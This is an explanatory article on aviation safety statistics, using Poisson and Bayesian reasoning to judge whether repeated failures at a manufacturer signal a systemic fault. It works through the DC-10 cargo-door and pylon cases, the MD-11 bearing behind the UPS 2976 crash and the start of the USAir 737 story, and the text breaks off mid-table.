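# When repeated failures at one aircraft manufacturer point to a systemic fault: base rates, Bayesian updating and aviation safety

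## The question, and the statistics needed to answer it

A systemic fault in aviation is a defect in a manufacturer's design, production or management that can cause more than one failure. Manufacturers build hundreds of airliners to the same design, so a weak latch or careless work at one factory can leave many aircraft with the same flaw. When several aircraft from one company crash, catch fire or lose parts within a short time, the question is whether the failures point to such a fault or happened close together by chance.

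Travellers face the question when they book flights. *Boeing vs Airbus, by Accident Statistics in the US*, on the flight-forecasting site Turbli, opens with a line its writer expects readers to have seen: "I will never fly Boeing again". After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025, the Indian press raised the question in pieces such as NDTV's *Is Airbus Safer Than Boeing?*. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) who now runs a safety centre at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told reporters in 2026 that the media and the public often ask "Is flying still safe?", according to McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk*.

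Regulators face the same question, but they have more power and their mistakes can do more harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and oversees their makers. It can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change the operation of an aircraft type, and it can ground the type. If the FAA grounds a sound aircraft, it costs airlines money and disrupts passengers' travel without making anyone safer. If it waits until the evidence is overwhelming, people may die in another crash caused by the same flaw.

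### Risk, fault and cause

"Is this maker safe?" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

A passenger usually wants to know the risk that a flight on one of the maker's aircraft ends in death. This risk is a rate, estimated by dividing the number of accidents by exposure, the number of flights or flight hours over which they happened. The estimate does not depend on why each accident happened.

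The FAA needs to know whether the manufacturer has a systemic fault, meaning one in its designs, factories or management. A company can have such a fault even if its aircraft have never killed anyone, and inspectors may establish it by finding loose bolts on parked aircraft.

Accident investigators, such as those at the NTSB, use wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance logs to try to find the cause of a single accident. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot make rules, so its findings affect the fleet only when the FAA or the manufacturer acts on them.

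Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents to large Western-built jets in 2025. In one, a TUI Airways 737 MAX struck swans after leaving London. In another, a United Airlines 737 MAX collided with an object while cruising over Moab, Utah. Both accidents belong in a measure of risk, but they aren't evidence about Boeing's factories.

A traveller and a regulator can look at the same facts and reasonably act differently. Suppose an aircraft type has one fatal crash per 10 million flights, and a hidden fault adds one more per 10 million. The fault has doubled the risk, but a passenger still has about a 1 in 5 million chance of a fatal crash on each flight and might sensibly board. If the type makes 10 million flights a year, the regulator should expect the fault to cause an average of one extra crash a year until somebody fixes it.

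### Design, production and management

A design fault is present in every aircraft of the type, however carefully workers assembled it. The same part should fail in similar conditions at different airlines, and the remedy is a redesign or a new procedure for pilots. A production fault affects only the aircraft that one factory or supplier built badly, perhaps during a few months, and the drawings may be sound. Failures should cluster by build date or production line, and the remedy starts with inspecting the affected aircraft.

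Management faults are harder to see because the failures they cause need not resemble one another. A company that hurries its engineers, plays down warnings or withholds information from the regulator may produce design errors on one model and assembly errors on another. A series of seemingly unrelated failures could therefore be the result of either chance or bad management.

Annual accident statistics are not designed to separate manufacturers' faults from airlines' faults. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) uses the standard category "System/Component Failure", which covers failures due to design, manufacturing or maintenance. In Boeing's regional tables, component failure (engines included) is the main category for 5 of the 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025. Even that number understates the manufacturer's role, because it includes the 2019 crash of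 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX but not the 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, which happened after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The tables list no component failures among fatal accidents in Asia and the Pacific, the region that includes Indonesia.

### How often airliners crash

The base rate is how often an event happens in the wider group, before anyone looks at the particular case. For fatal airliner accidents it is very low, and the exact figure varies between sources.

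Airbus reports three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. Boeing uses slightly narrower definitions and counts 33.1 million departures for the year. It counts 31 fatal accidents over the ten years to 2025 and puts the fatal accident rate 60% below the previous decade's. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives a rate of one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. This is about twice Airbus's 2025 rate, partly because IATA includes turboprops. IATA counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, four of them involving jets.

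The fourth jet is presumably the Air India 787 whose crash killed 260 people. Both makers leave that crash out of their rates because no official investigation has yet classified its cause, so the 787 has a fatal hull-loss rate of 0.00 in Boeing's April 2026 edition. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. Adding the crash would raise Airbus' figure for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11 per million.

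Boeing also gives lifetime rates by aircraft type, in fatal hull losses per million departures: 0.08 for the 737NG (the generation before the MAX), 0.07 for the original Airbus A320 family, 0.04 for its successor, the A320neo, and 0.27 for the 737 MAX. The A320neo rate is based on one accident, so a second would double it, and the MAX rate is based on two.

Airbus sorts jets by cockpit technology instead. It reports ten-year averages of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation, which has computer-mediated "fly-by-wire" controls, and 0.14 for the generation before. This grouping is not entirely neutral between manufacturers, because Airbus aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025, and the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is in the older group because of its controls.

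Passengers may prefer a measure of their own risk. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on one for decades. Deaths per mile travelled is a poor measure, since the danger of a flight has almost nothing to do with its length. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, compares two better ones. Death risk per flight is the chance of dying on a flight picked at random, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts the same whether the cabin was full or a third full. Death risk per boarding is the chance that a passenger picked at random from everyone who boarded was killed. The two differ because aircraft with fatalities in 2008–2017 carried 62 passengers on average, against 102 for all flights. Risk per flight therefore overstates the danger to passengers, and Barnett now prefers the per-boarding figure.

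By that measure, flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the newest results, from Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Worldwide, there was one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 7.9 million in the decade before and one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. In the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China and India, the 2018–2022 figure was about one per 80 million.

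Death tolls, however, are a bad guide to whether safety has changed. Those two groups of countries had 153 passenger deaths in 2018–2022, and 123 of them came from a single China Eastern crash. Without it, the measured risk would have been about a fifth as large. *Statistical Assessment of Safety Levels of Railway Operators* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) makes the same point about trains. Europe had exactly three severe level-crossing accidents in each of several years, but the deaths in those years ranged from 3 to 33. A statistical test on a rise from 3 deaths to 11 would indicate a decline in safety, even though the number of accidents was the same. It is therefore better to count events than deaths when judging a manufacturer.

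Accident counts need to be compared with a measure of exposure, such as the number of aircraft in service. Boeing built 14,031 of the 30,660 large jets in service, or 46%, so its aircraft should be involved in nearly half of all accidents even if every manufacturer is equally good. In Boeing's list for 2025, 18 of the 36 accidents involved Boeing aircraft, including one MD-11 (Boeing absorbed its maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997). Ten of the 36 were tail strikes on landing, involving Boeing, Airbus and Embraer jets.

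### An invented maker with six incidents

Suppose a manufacturer's aircraft normally have one serious incident per million flights. We would expect two incidents in the latest 2 million flights, but there have been six. These numbers are all invented.

How often would luck alone do that? The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, the formula for how many rare, independent events to expect over a given exposure. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly n events is

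P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Braband and Schäbe explain why it suits accidents: it arises mathematically when many small, independent chances of a rare event add up, and the exposure can be time, train-kilometres or, here, flights. The real record gives a feel for how uneven chance is. Boeing's 31 fatal accidents in ten years average 3.1 a year. With nothing changing at all, the formula predicts six or more in about one year out of eleven, and none in about one year out of twenty-two.

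For the invented maker, μ is 2, and the probabilities of 0 to 5 incidents add up to 98.3%. Chance alone would therefore produce six or more incidents about 1.7% of the time.

The 1.7% is the probability of the evidence if there is no systemic fault. The regulator wants the probability of a fault given the evidence, which also depends on how probable six incidents would be if there were a fault and on how plausible a fault was to begin with. It is a common mistake to subtract 1.7% from 100% and conclude that the probability of a systemic fault is 98.3%.

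Bayes' rule puts these together. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence has the name "likelihood", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls an unfortunate but now unavoidable choice of term. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

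odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before give the prior probability and the odds after give the posterior.

Suppose a systemic fault would triple the incident rate, from two expected incidents in 2 million flights to six. The Poisson formula gives exactly six incidents a probability of 16.1% if there is a fault and 1.2% if there is none. The ratio of these probabilities simplifies to 3⁶ × e⁻⁴, or about 13. The factor 3⁶ appears because each of the six incidents is three times as likely under the fault, and e⁻⁴ lowers the ratio because we would expect four more incidents with the fault than without it.

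If the regulator gave a systemic fault a 10% prior probability, the prior odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 13.35 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 60%. The table shows how quickly this probability changes with the count.

| Incidents in 2 million flights | Probability if no fault | Probability if a fault triples the rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
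|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.1% | 4.5% | 0.16 | 2% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 13.4% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 16.1% | 13 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 10.3% | 120 | 93% |

Double the expected number of incidents barely shifts the regulator's opinion. Each further incident triples the odds.

The prior matters just as much. After six incidents, someone who initially gave a fault only a 1% chance should put it at about 12%, and someone who began at 50% should put it at 93%. Choosing a prior is difficult because it depends on which past cases one treats as comparable.

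The likelihood ratio also depends on how much the fault is assumed to raise the incident rate. If a fault would double the rate, the ratio is 8.7. If it would multiply the rate by ten, the ratio falls to about 0.015, because such a fault should have produced around twenty incidents rather than six. Tripling the rate fits six incidents best, so 13 is the highest ratio this count can give in favor of a fault over chance. The calculation also assumes that nobody picked this stretch of flying because it contained six incidents, and news coverage often violates that assumption.

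The same calculation can include other evidence. Suppose inspectors then find badly fitted parts, and that such a find is five times more likely at a maker with a systemic fault than at one without. If this evidence is independent of the count, the odds rise from about 1.5 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, and the probability rises to 88%. The cause of a single accident can be included in the same way, because a known mechanism can have a large likelihood ratio of its own.

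A regulator still has to turn a probability into a decision. Braband and Schäbe describe a fixed rule used by the Swiss rail authority, which treats a train operator's safety as potentially worse when the probability of a deterioration passes 0.75, and as probably worse when it passes 0.9. They doubt the lower threshold, since a quarter of the time it would lead to a warning about an operator whose safety had not changed. The invented aircraft maker, at 60%, would fall below both thresholds. A sensible threshold, though, depends on what is at stake and on what the response costs. Ordering an inspection at 60%, or well below it, seems easy to defend when the alternative may be a crash, but grounding a whole fleet needs a higher probability.

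### How much do makers really differ?

The odds calculation allowed for two kinds of maker, a normal one and one with triple the rate. Real makers could lie anywhere on a range. The standard way to handle this is the gamma-Poisson model, in which a "gamma" distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, describes how rates vary from maker to maker. After new data arrive, the best estimate of this maker's rate is

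(a + events) / (b + exposure)

A reliability text from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, suggests an intuitive way to read the two constants, with a as the number of failures in effect already seen and b as the time in service over which they occurred. In its worked example, a component fails once in 525,600 units of service time, which alone gives a failure rate of 1.9 per million. Adding earlier experience equivalent to 5.44 failures in 7.78 million units lowers the estimate to 0.78 per million.

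In the earlier example, a maker had six incidents in 2 million flights, against a normal rate of one per million. If makers are known to differ little, one might set a = b = 20, as though this maker had already had 20 incidents in 20 million flights. The estimated rate is then 26/22, or 1.18 per million. If makers may differ widely, one might set a = b = 1, which gives 7/3, or 2.33 per million. The same data raise the estimated rate by 18% in the first case and more than double it in the second.

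| Assumption | Range covering nine makers in ten (incidents per million flights) | Estimate after 6 incidents in 2 million flights | Estimate after 60 incidents in 20 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 20 | 0.66 to 1.39 | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| a = b = 5 | 0.39 to 1.83 | 1.57 | 2.60 |
| a = b = 1 | 0.05 to 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.90 |

Each estimate is a weighted average of the normal rate (1) and the maker's own recent rate (3). The weight on the recent rate is exposure / (b + exposure), which is 9% in the top row and 67% in the bottom one. With ten times as much flying at the same recent rate, even the estimate from the most sceptical prior rises to twice the normal rate. Prior assumptions matter less as data accumulate, but data on fatal accidents accumulate very slowly.

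So the size of the update depends on how much manufacturers really vary, which is partly an empirical question. Boeing and Airbus have similar overall records. Jalopnik's *Boeing Vs. Airbus Safety* reports 0.39 aircraft-related incidents per million US departures for Boeing and 0.38 for Airbus, excluding maintenance cases. NDTV reports 60 accidents for Boeing and 50 for Airbus in 2013–2022, with almost equal fatality rates after adjusting for the number of flights.

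Turbli's list of accidents and incidents due to malfunctioning systems in US service, from 2014 to September 2024, has 33 for Boeing and 9 for Airbus. Boeing aircraft made about three times as many US flights, so equal rates would give Boeing 31 or 32 of the 42. In the last three years of the list, the split was 17 to 2. If Boeing had three times as many flights and the same rate as Airbus, a split at least that uneven against Boeing would occur by chance about 11% of the time. This figure is only approximate, because many of the entries are engine failures and other companies make the engines.

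All this supports something like the top row of the table, at least for company-wide averages. But a fault that affects one type for two years almost vanishes in an average covering every Boeing. The 737 MAX has had two fatal hull losses, which at 0.27 per million departures implies about 7.4 million departures. At the 737NG's rate, one would expect 0.6 such losses in that many departures, and two or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Most of those departures came after Boeing had changed the software behind both crashes, so the MAX's overall rate understates the rate for the aircraft as first sold.

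Elsewhere in aviation, the variation in risk can be large or small. Barnett tested whether death risk differed among rich countries in 2008–2017 and found less variation than chance would usually produce, so a single crash in one of them should hardly change our view of its airlines. In the middle group of countries, by contrast, China's risk per boarding was about a tenth of the others'.

Differences between airports are also real. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) covers 27,079 runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway where they should not be) at 565 US airports with control towers. An airport one standard deviation above the mean had 2.84 times the average rate. The spread of rates between airports (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.94 in the raw figures and 0.89 after correction for chance. A gamma distribution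 with a = 1 has a spread of 1, and one with a = 20 has a spread of 0.22, so airports resemble the bottom row of the table.

Small counts mislead even there. The FAA flags a runway location for attention after three incursions in one calendar year, regardless of traffic. Kolomiiets objects that this rule partly selects locations that were just unlucky. Locations picked after an unlucky year will tend to improve the next year even if nothing is done, an effect called regression to the mean, and the FAA's remedies may then get the credit.

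With 565 airports, one can measure how much airports differ and use that to decide how far to trust each one's recent record. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, which is too few for the same method. A regulator facing a run of failures needs another source for its prior, and the most useful one is what investigators eventually found in earlier cases.

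## The DC-10 cargo door and the MD-11 engine mount: earlier failures that were judged minor

After a crash, investigators often find a precursor, which is an earlier, less harmful failure with the same mechanism. Precursors are more common than crashes, so they can supplement the scarce data on fatal accidents. But in two episodes about fifty years apart, engineers and officials knew of precursors and judged them minor. The episodes involved the DC-10, a three-engined McDonnell Douglas aircraft that entered service in 1971, and its successor, the MD-11. Boeing has been responsible for both types since it took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

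### The door that opened over Windsor

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 left Detroit for Buffalo with 67 people aboard. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, its rear cargo door blew off. The hold lost its pressure at once, and the air still in the cabin pushed part of the cabin floor down into it. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor's beams. The pilots lost the rudder, much of their control over the plane's pitch, and the rear engine, but they got back to Detroit. Eleven people had minor injuries.

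The door opened outwards, so its latches had to hold it against the cabin pressure. An electric motor drove four latches around rollers on the door sill. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins would not fit, so the handle was not supposed to move and the open vent was supposed to keep the aircraft from pressurising.

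The NTSB's *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario* (1973) describes how the cargo door's locking system failed. The worker in Detroit could not close the handle by hand, so he pushed it with his knee. This left the vent door crooked, and he showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft go. McDonnell Douglas later found in tests that a force of about 120 pounds bent the linkage enough to stow the handle without the pins in place. The same bending could also trip the switch for the warning light, so one hard push could defeat every safeguard.

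A DC-10 cargo hatch had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the FAA ordered a correction. On 30 May 1972, two weeks before Windsor, McDonnell Douglas sent airlines a service bulletin, a recommendation they were free to ignore. Three operators had reported latch motors that failed to drive the latches, and the company proposed thicker wiring. The only harm the bulletin mentioned was flight delays. American had not yet made the change. Mechanics had noted in March that the door on the Windsor aircraft would not close electrically.

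### An informal agreement

On 6 July 1972, the NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle and the vent unless the pins were fully engaged. It also recommended adding relief vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that losing a door would not collapse the floor.

FAA Administrator John Shaffer replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the modifications described in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He wrote that complete venting might not be feasible, but that the FAA would consider it. The NTSB answered in February 1973 that even partial venting could save the floor from complete collapse.

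Shaffer's letter did not mention a binding order. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), the FAA's western regional office had begun to prepare an airworthiness directive when Shaffer intervened and agreed with the head of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division that the company would issue service bulletins and run its own campaign to modify the fleet. Writers on the case usually call this the "gentleman's agreement".

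One explanation is commercial. The encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case* points out that the FAA then had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe, and that a public order would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival aircraft. This is an inference about motive, though the FAA's own history of the case also mentions the fierce competition among wide-body manufacturers.

Some engineers were more worried than the FAA. On 27 June 1972 Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the cargo doors, wrote a memorandum to his managers. He expected the DC-10 fleet to lose aircraft over its working life of twenty years or more unless the design changed, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Convair's managers decided not to pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, reasoning that it must already know of the problem.

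### Ermenonville, March 1974

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet its rear cargo door also came off, and the floor collapsed. This time the cabin above the hold was full of passengers, so the floor carried a heavier load, and its collapse cut all the cables to the horizontal tail. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

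The French commission of inquiry found that the aircraft lacked a support plate meant to stop anyone from forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas had specified the plate in a bulletin after Windsor, and its records listed the plate as fitted before delivery. The lock pins were also wrongly adjusted, so the ground worker in Paris could close the door without unusual force. The commission wrote that the Windsor accident had already made all these risks evident. It recommended that authorities issue binding orders whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever the cost.

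According to the FAA's history, it is unclear whether an order in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the records wrongly showed the work as done. That is a fair objection to an order that merely repeated the bulletins, but the NTSB had asked for more than that. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), it told the FAA that the order issued three days after the crash was the first mandatory action on the door and still fell short of the 1972 recommendation. McDonnell Douglas had offered a lock that did meet the recommendation in October 1973, again as an optional change. Relief vents might have saved the aircraft even with a badly fitted lock, because they would have worked regardless of why the door opened.

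Over the following months the FAA made the new lock compulsory and ordered stronger floors or better venting. The floor order also covered the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the Airbus A300, so the weakness was not unique to McDonnell Douglas. The FAA did not review the cargo doors of other types until 1989, when a door tore off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. A door had also opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987, and the NTSB listed the slow response of Boeing and the FAA to that incident as a contributing cause of the 1989 accident.

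### Chicago, May 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine as it lifted off from Chicago. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died.

An airliner should be able to climb away after losing an engine. Here the engine tore away its pylon, the structure joining it to the wing, and about three feet of the wing's front edge, cutting hydraulic lines. Only the fluid trapped in those lines held the slats in place. Slats are movable panels that let a wing fly slowly without stalling, and when the outer ones on the left wing retracted, that wing's stall speed rose to 159 knots. The electrical failure that followed the loss of the engine disabled the stall warning, and the pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit. They followed the standard engine-failure procedure and slowed to 6 knots below the new stall speed. The left wing stalled and the aircraft rolled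 over.

The NTSB's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979) traces the break in the pylon to work done eight weeks earlier, when American's mechanics removed the engine and pylon to replace the spherical bearings that join the pylon to the wing. McDonnell Douglas's instructions were to take the engine off first, but American removed both as one unit on a forklift to save time. The pylon weighed 1,865 pounds alone and 13,477 with the engine. Tests showed that a slip of 0.4 inches or less could open a seven-inch crack in a flange at the back of the pylon. Investigators found nine cases of such damage, all after forklift removals, at American and Continental Airlines.

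Continental had found and repaired two of its cracked flanges before the crash, in December 1978 and February 1979. It blamed both on maintenance error, and McDonnell Douglas agreed. McDonnell Douglas mentioned the first crack in a circular to airlines but did not explain how it had happened, and the people in charge of pylon work at American never saw the circular. Neither Continental nor McDonnell Douglas had to tell the FAA, because the damage had occurred during maintenance. The NTSB thought the second report, of nearly identical damage in the same place, should have prompted McDonnell Douglas to ask whether the procedure was at fault.

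The FAA's response shows how quickly a reasonable estimate can change. It ordered inspections three days after the crash. The early results pointed to the forklift, because the cracks were turning up at the two airlines that used it. But on 5 June inspectors found cracks that seemed unrelated to the forklift, according to an FAA chronology reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). Such cracks were much more likely if the design was weak. The next day the FAA's Administrator, Langhorne Bond, suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the design approval that every aircraft of a type needs to fly. The suspension grounded 138 aircraft at eight US airlines, according to The Air Current, and lasted 37 days. By then the FAA's teams had concluded that the forklift had caused the damage to the Chicago aircraft.

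That does not make the suspension a mistake. Bond did not know the cause, and one of the two explanations still open implied that any DC-10 might lose an engine. The inspections also found factory faults. The NTSB (1979) reported that 31 aircraft had left the assembly line with defective fasteners in their pylons, including one aircraft with 26 of them. It judged that these had not caused the crash. Counting such faults can still make one aircraft type look worse than others, because inspectors who take it apart after a crash will find defects that nobody has looked for on the other types.

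### Did the door and the engine belong to one pattern?

The NTSB found that damage from improper maintenance led to the engine's separation. The contributing causes it listed were the pylon's vulnerability to such damage, the design of the slats, poor FAA surveillance and the failure to pass on what Continental had learned. People could therefore cite the report to blame either the airline or the manufacturer.

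The case for separate causes is strong at the level of parts. The latch and the flange had nothing in common. Many mechanics had removed and refitted DC-10 pylons without damaging them, and another airline had removed the engine and pylon together by a different method without trouble. If the pylon had been failing under normal use, cracks like the one at Chicago should have appeared at airlines that followed the manufacturer's instructions.

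The two accidents share a design weakness, however. In both, a mistake by someone on the ground broke one part, and the break disabled the systems the pilots needed to save the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas had routed control cables through a floor that could collapse and had run the hydraulic lines for the slats where an engine could cut them as it broke away. The company had not analysed what would happen if a pylon came off, because it treated that as equivalent to losing a wing. The NTSB rejected the comparison, since a DC-10 can fly without an engine and pylons had failed before.

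After both Windsor and the Continental cracks, the company treated a worker's error as the explanation, but the error was also evidence that the design left little room for mistakes.

This is moderate evidence of a fault in how McDonnell Douglas designed aircraft and dealt with reports. It would be stronger if other manufacturers had done much better, but certification rules did not then require the analysis that would have exposed the slat problem, and the floors of rival aircraft needed work too. The NTSB worried that the whole industry had fallen into a "climate of complacency". A hypothesis as broad as "this company does not foresee how people will misuse its aircraft" fits many accidents, so a second crash that fits it should not raise its probability by much.

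A passengers' association had gone to court to force the grounding, which the FAA at first opposed. Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso studied how travellers responded once the DC-10 was back in service, and later researchers usually cite their 1983 paper, *After the Crash*, as evidence that passengers did not avoid the aircraft for long. That behaviour may have been sensible, because the airlines had stopped using forklifts in this way and the FAA now required checks on the fastenings of the rear pylon bearing every 100 flying hours.

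### The bearing in the MD-11's engine mount

On 4 November 2025 an MD-11 freighter, UPS flight 2976, lost its left engine and pylon as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. It never rose more than 29 feet above the ground and flew for 22 seconds. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

The failed part was a spherical bearing in the rear engine mount, the same kind of part that American's mechanics were replacing in 1979. Two thick metal rings on the pylon, called lugs, sit side by side around the bearing. A bolt through the bearing joins them to a fitting on the wing. The bearing lets the joint swivel and spreads the load across the two lugs. Fatigue cracks started in a grease groove on the inside of the bearing's outer collar, called the race. When the race broke, the load shifted, and cracks grew in the lugs until both broke.

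NTSB investigators found ten earlier failures of this bearing on MD-11s, going back to 2002. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives approximate dates for nine of them.

| Date | What mechanics found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Race broken in half, one lug bent | Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the surrounding bulkhead later; investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
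| August 2007 | Broken race on a FedEx aircraft | FedEx told the FAA; Boeing approved the repair, apparently without knowing that the bearing had broken |
| September 2007 | Broken race and a cracked lug | Boeing's review board decided that it was "not a safety issue" |
| 2008 to early 2009 | Three more reports, one with a deformed lug | Boeing added one of them, from a UPS aircraft, to the 2007 case |
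| 2020 to 2022 | Three more failures | The last, on a FedEx aircraft, reached neither Boeing nor the FAA |

In 2007 Boeing reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. Its analysis showed that lug cracks would barely grow and that if one lug did break, the other would hold the engine. Mechanics also inspected the area visually every 30 months. On that basis Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new part to operators in a May 2008 service letter, a format that manufacturers normally keep for routine information. Boeing did not mention the cracked lug in the letter.

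Boeing revised the letter in February 2011. The company now told operators of four failures on three aircraft, according to Claims Journal (2026), but again did not mention damaged lugs. It also said that a failure would not create a "safety of flight condition". Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had described bearing race failures as a safety of flight condition in a 1980 bulletin. He was surprised that Boeing had not done the same in 2011.

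Three years later Boeing asked the FAA to raise the limit for the first advanced inspection of the lugs and many other parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Boeing based the new limit on a fatigue calculation, and the FAA agreed to it. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made 6,058 flights.

### What Boeing, the FAA and UPS said

At an NTSB hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026, Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations at Boeing's airliner division, could not explain why his predecessors had sent only some of the failures for safety review. Boeing no longer had its analysis of the 2002 case. Hirsch testified that by today's standards the company would have to report to the FAA the failures that led to the 2011 letter.

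Melanie Violette of the FAA said that information about the actual crack in the lug had not reached Boeing's process for reporting safety concerns to the agency. With that information, she said, the decision "might very well have been different". UPS had reviewed both letters and decided that neither required action. Its director of engineering, David Springer, said the airline relied on the manufacturer to say whether a problem was critical to safety.

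In a submission that the NTSB published in July, UPS repeated that it had never required the more detailed bearing inspections, because Boeing had wrongly said that a failure would not endanger the aircraft (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). Boeing and FAA officials had admitted at the hearing that they misunderstood the risk. Guzzetti told Funk that Boeing, the FAA, UPS and the maintenance contractor had all played some part. Mechanics can hardly see the bearing without removing the engine, so the 30-month visual checks were weak protection.

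UPS's argument about the letters is good but incomplete, because Boeing had recommended a better bearing and pointed to a known weakness, and an airline is free to do more than the manufacturer asks. The NTSB had not apportioned responsibility or published its final report by early December 2026. In July it expected to publish the report in late 2026 or early 2027.

McDonnell Douglas designed the part that failed, so the crash is weak evidence about Boeing's own designs or factories. But Boeing made the decisions from 2002 to 2014, and they are evidence of how it handled bad news about aircraft already in service.

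### Why the count mattered less than the consequences

The expected number of crashes from a defect is

expected crashes = number of failures × chance that one failure leads to a crash

The FAA's method for forecasting deaths from a known defect includes a factor like the chance that each failure causes a crash. Ten failures with a 1 in 10 chance each imply one expected crash, while a hundred failures with a 1 in 10,000 chance each imply one hundredth of a crash. Boeing had in effect set this chance to zero, so the expected number of crashes stayed at zero however many failures were reported.

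Ten bearing failures without a crash are only weak evidence for Boeing's view. If each broken bearing had a 10% chance of tearing off the engine, ten in a row would pass without a crash about 35% of the time. With a 20% chance, they would do so about 11% of the time. If we start by treating every value of this chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n harmless failures the probability that the next one is a disaster is 1/(n + 2). That gives 1 in 12 after the ten bearing failures, and 1 in 3 after Windsor, when one door had been lost in service and nobody killed.

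Engineers can get some idea of the risk by analysing the structure. Suppose Boeing was 95% sure that the second lug would hold, and that if it was wrong, each failure had a 10% chance of causing a crash. (These figures, and the ones that follow, are invented.) Ten harmless failures would reduce the probability that the analysis was wrong only from 5% to about 2%.

Damage to the lugs is much better evidence, because Boeing's argument depended on the lugs staying sound. Three of the ten failures had bent, cracked or deformed a lug, and Boeing knew of all three. If such damage is ten times as likely when the analysis is wrong as when it is right, one damaged lug would raise the probability of an error from 2% to about 16%, and a second would raise it to 65%. The increase would be smaller if the cases were not independent, but even at 16%, the chance that the next broken bearing would cause a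 crash is about 1 in 60. That risk seems high enough to justify removing engines to inspect the bearings.

Applegate reasoned this way in 1972. His only evidence from service was one door opening, which killed no one, and he thought through what losing a door would do to the floor and the cables.

The FAA also could not have found the MD-11 problem by looking for large counts. Brian Knaup, an FAA manager, testified at the hearing that Boeing alone sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Over two decades, the FAA received reports of four of the ten bearing failures.

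## The Boeing 737 rudder and USAir's five crashes

Investigators took more than four years to decide what had failed on USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994, whereas they soon knew which part had broken on the DC-10 and the MD-11. The 737 was level at 6,000 feet and 190 knots when it flew into the wake of an airliner ahead, rolled left and dived. It hit the ground 28 seconds later, killing all 132 people on board.

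The crash of USAir flight 427 was the airline's fifth fatal crash in five years, which suggested a problem at USAir. But it was also the second time in under four years that a 737 had rolled out of control on its way in to land, and nobody could explain either crash, so the aircraft itself was suspect. The first was United Airlines flight 585, which crashed at Colorado Springs in March 1991, killing all 25 people aboard.

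### The case against the airline

| Date | Place | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | LaGuardia, New York | Boeing 737 | Ran off the runway into the East River on take-off |
| February 1991 | Los Angeles | Boeing 737 | Landed on a runway where a controller had left a commuter aircraft waiting |
| March 1992 | LaGuardia, New York | Fokker F-28 | Crashed on take-off with ice on its wings |
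| July 1994 | Charlotte, North Carolina | DC-9 | Crashed in a thunderstorm |
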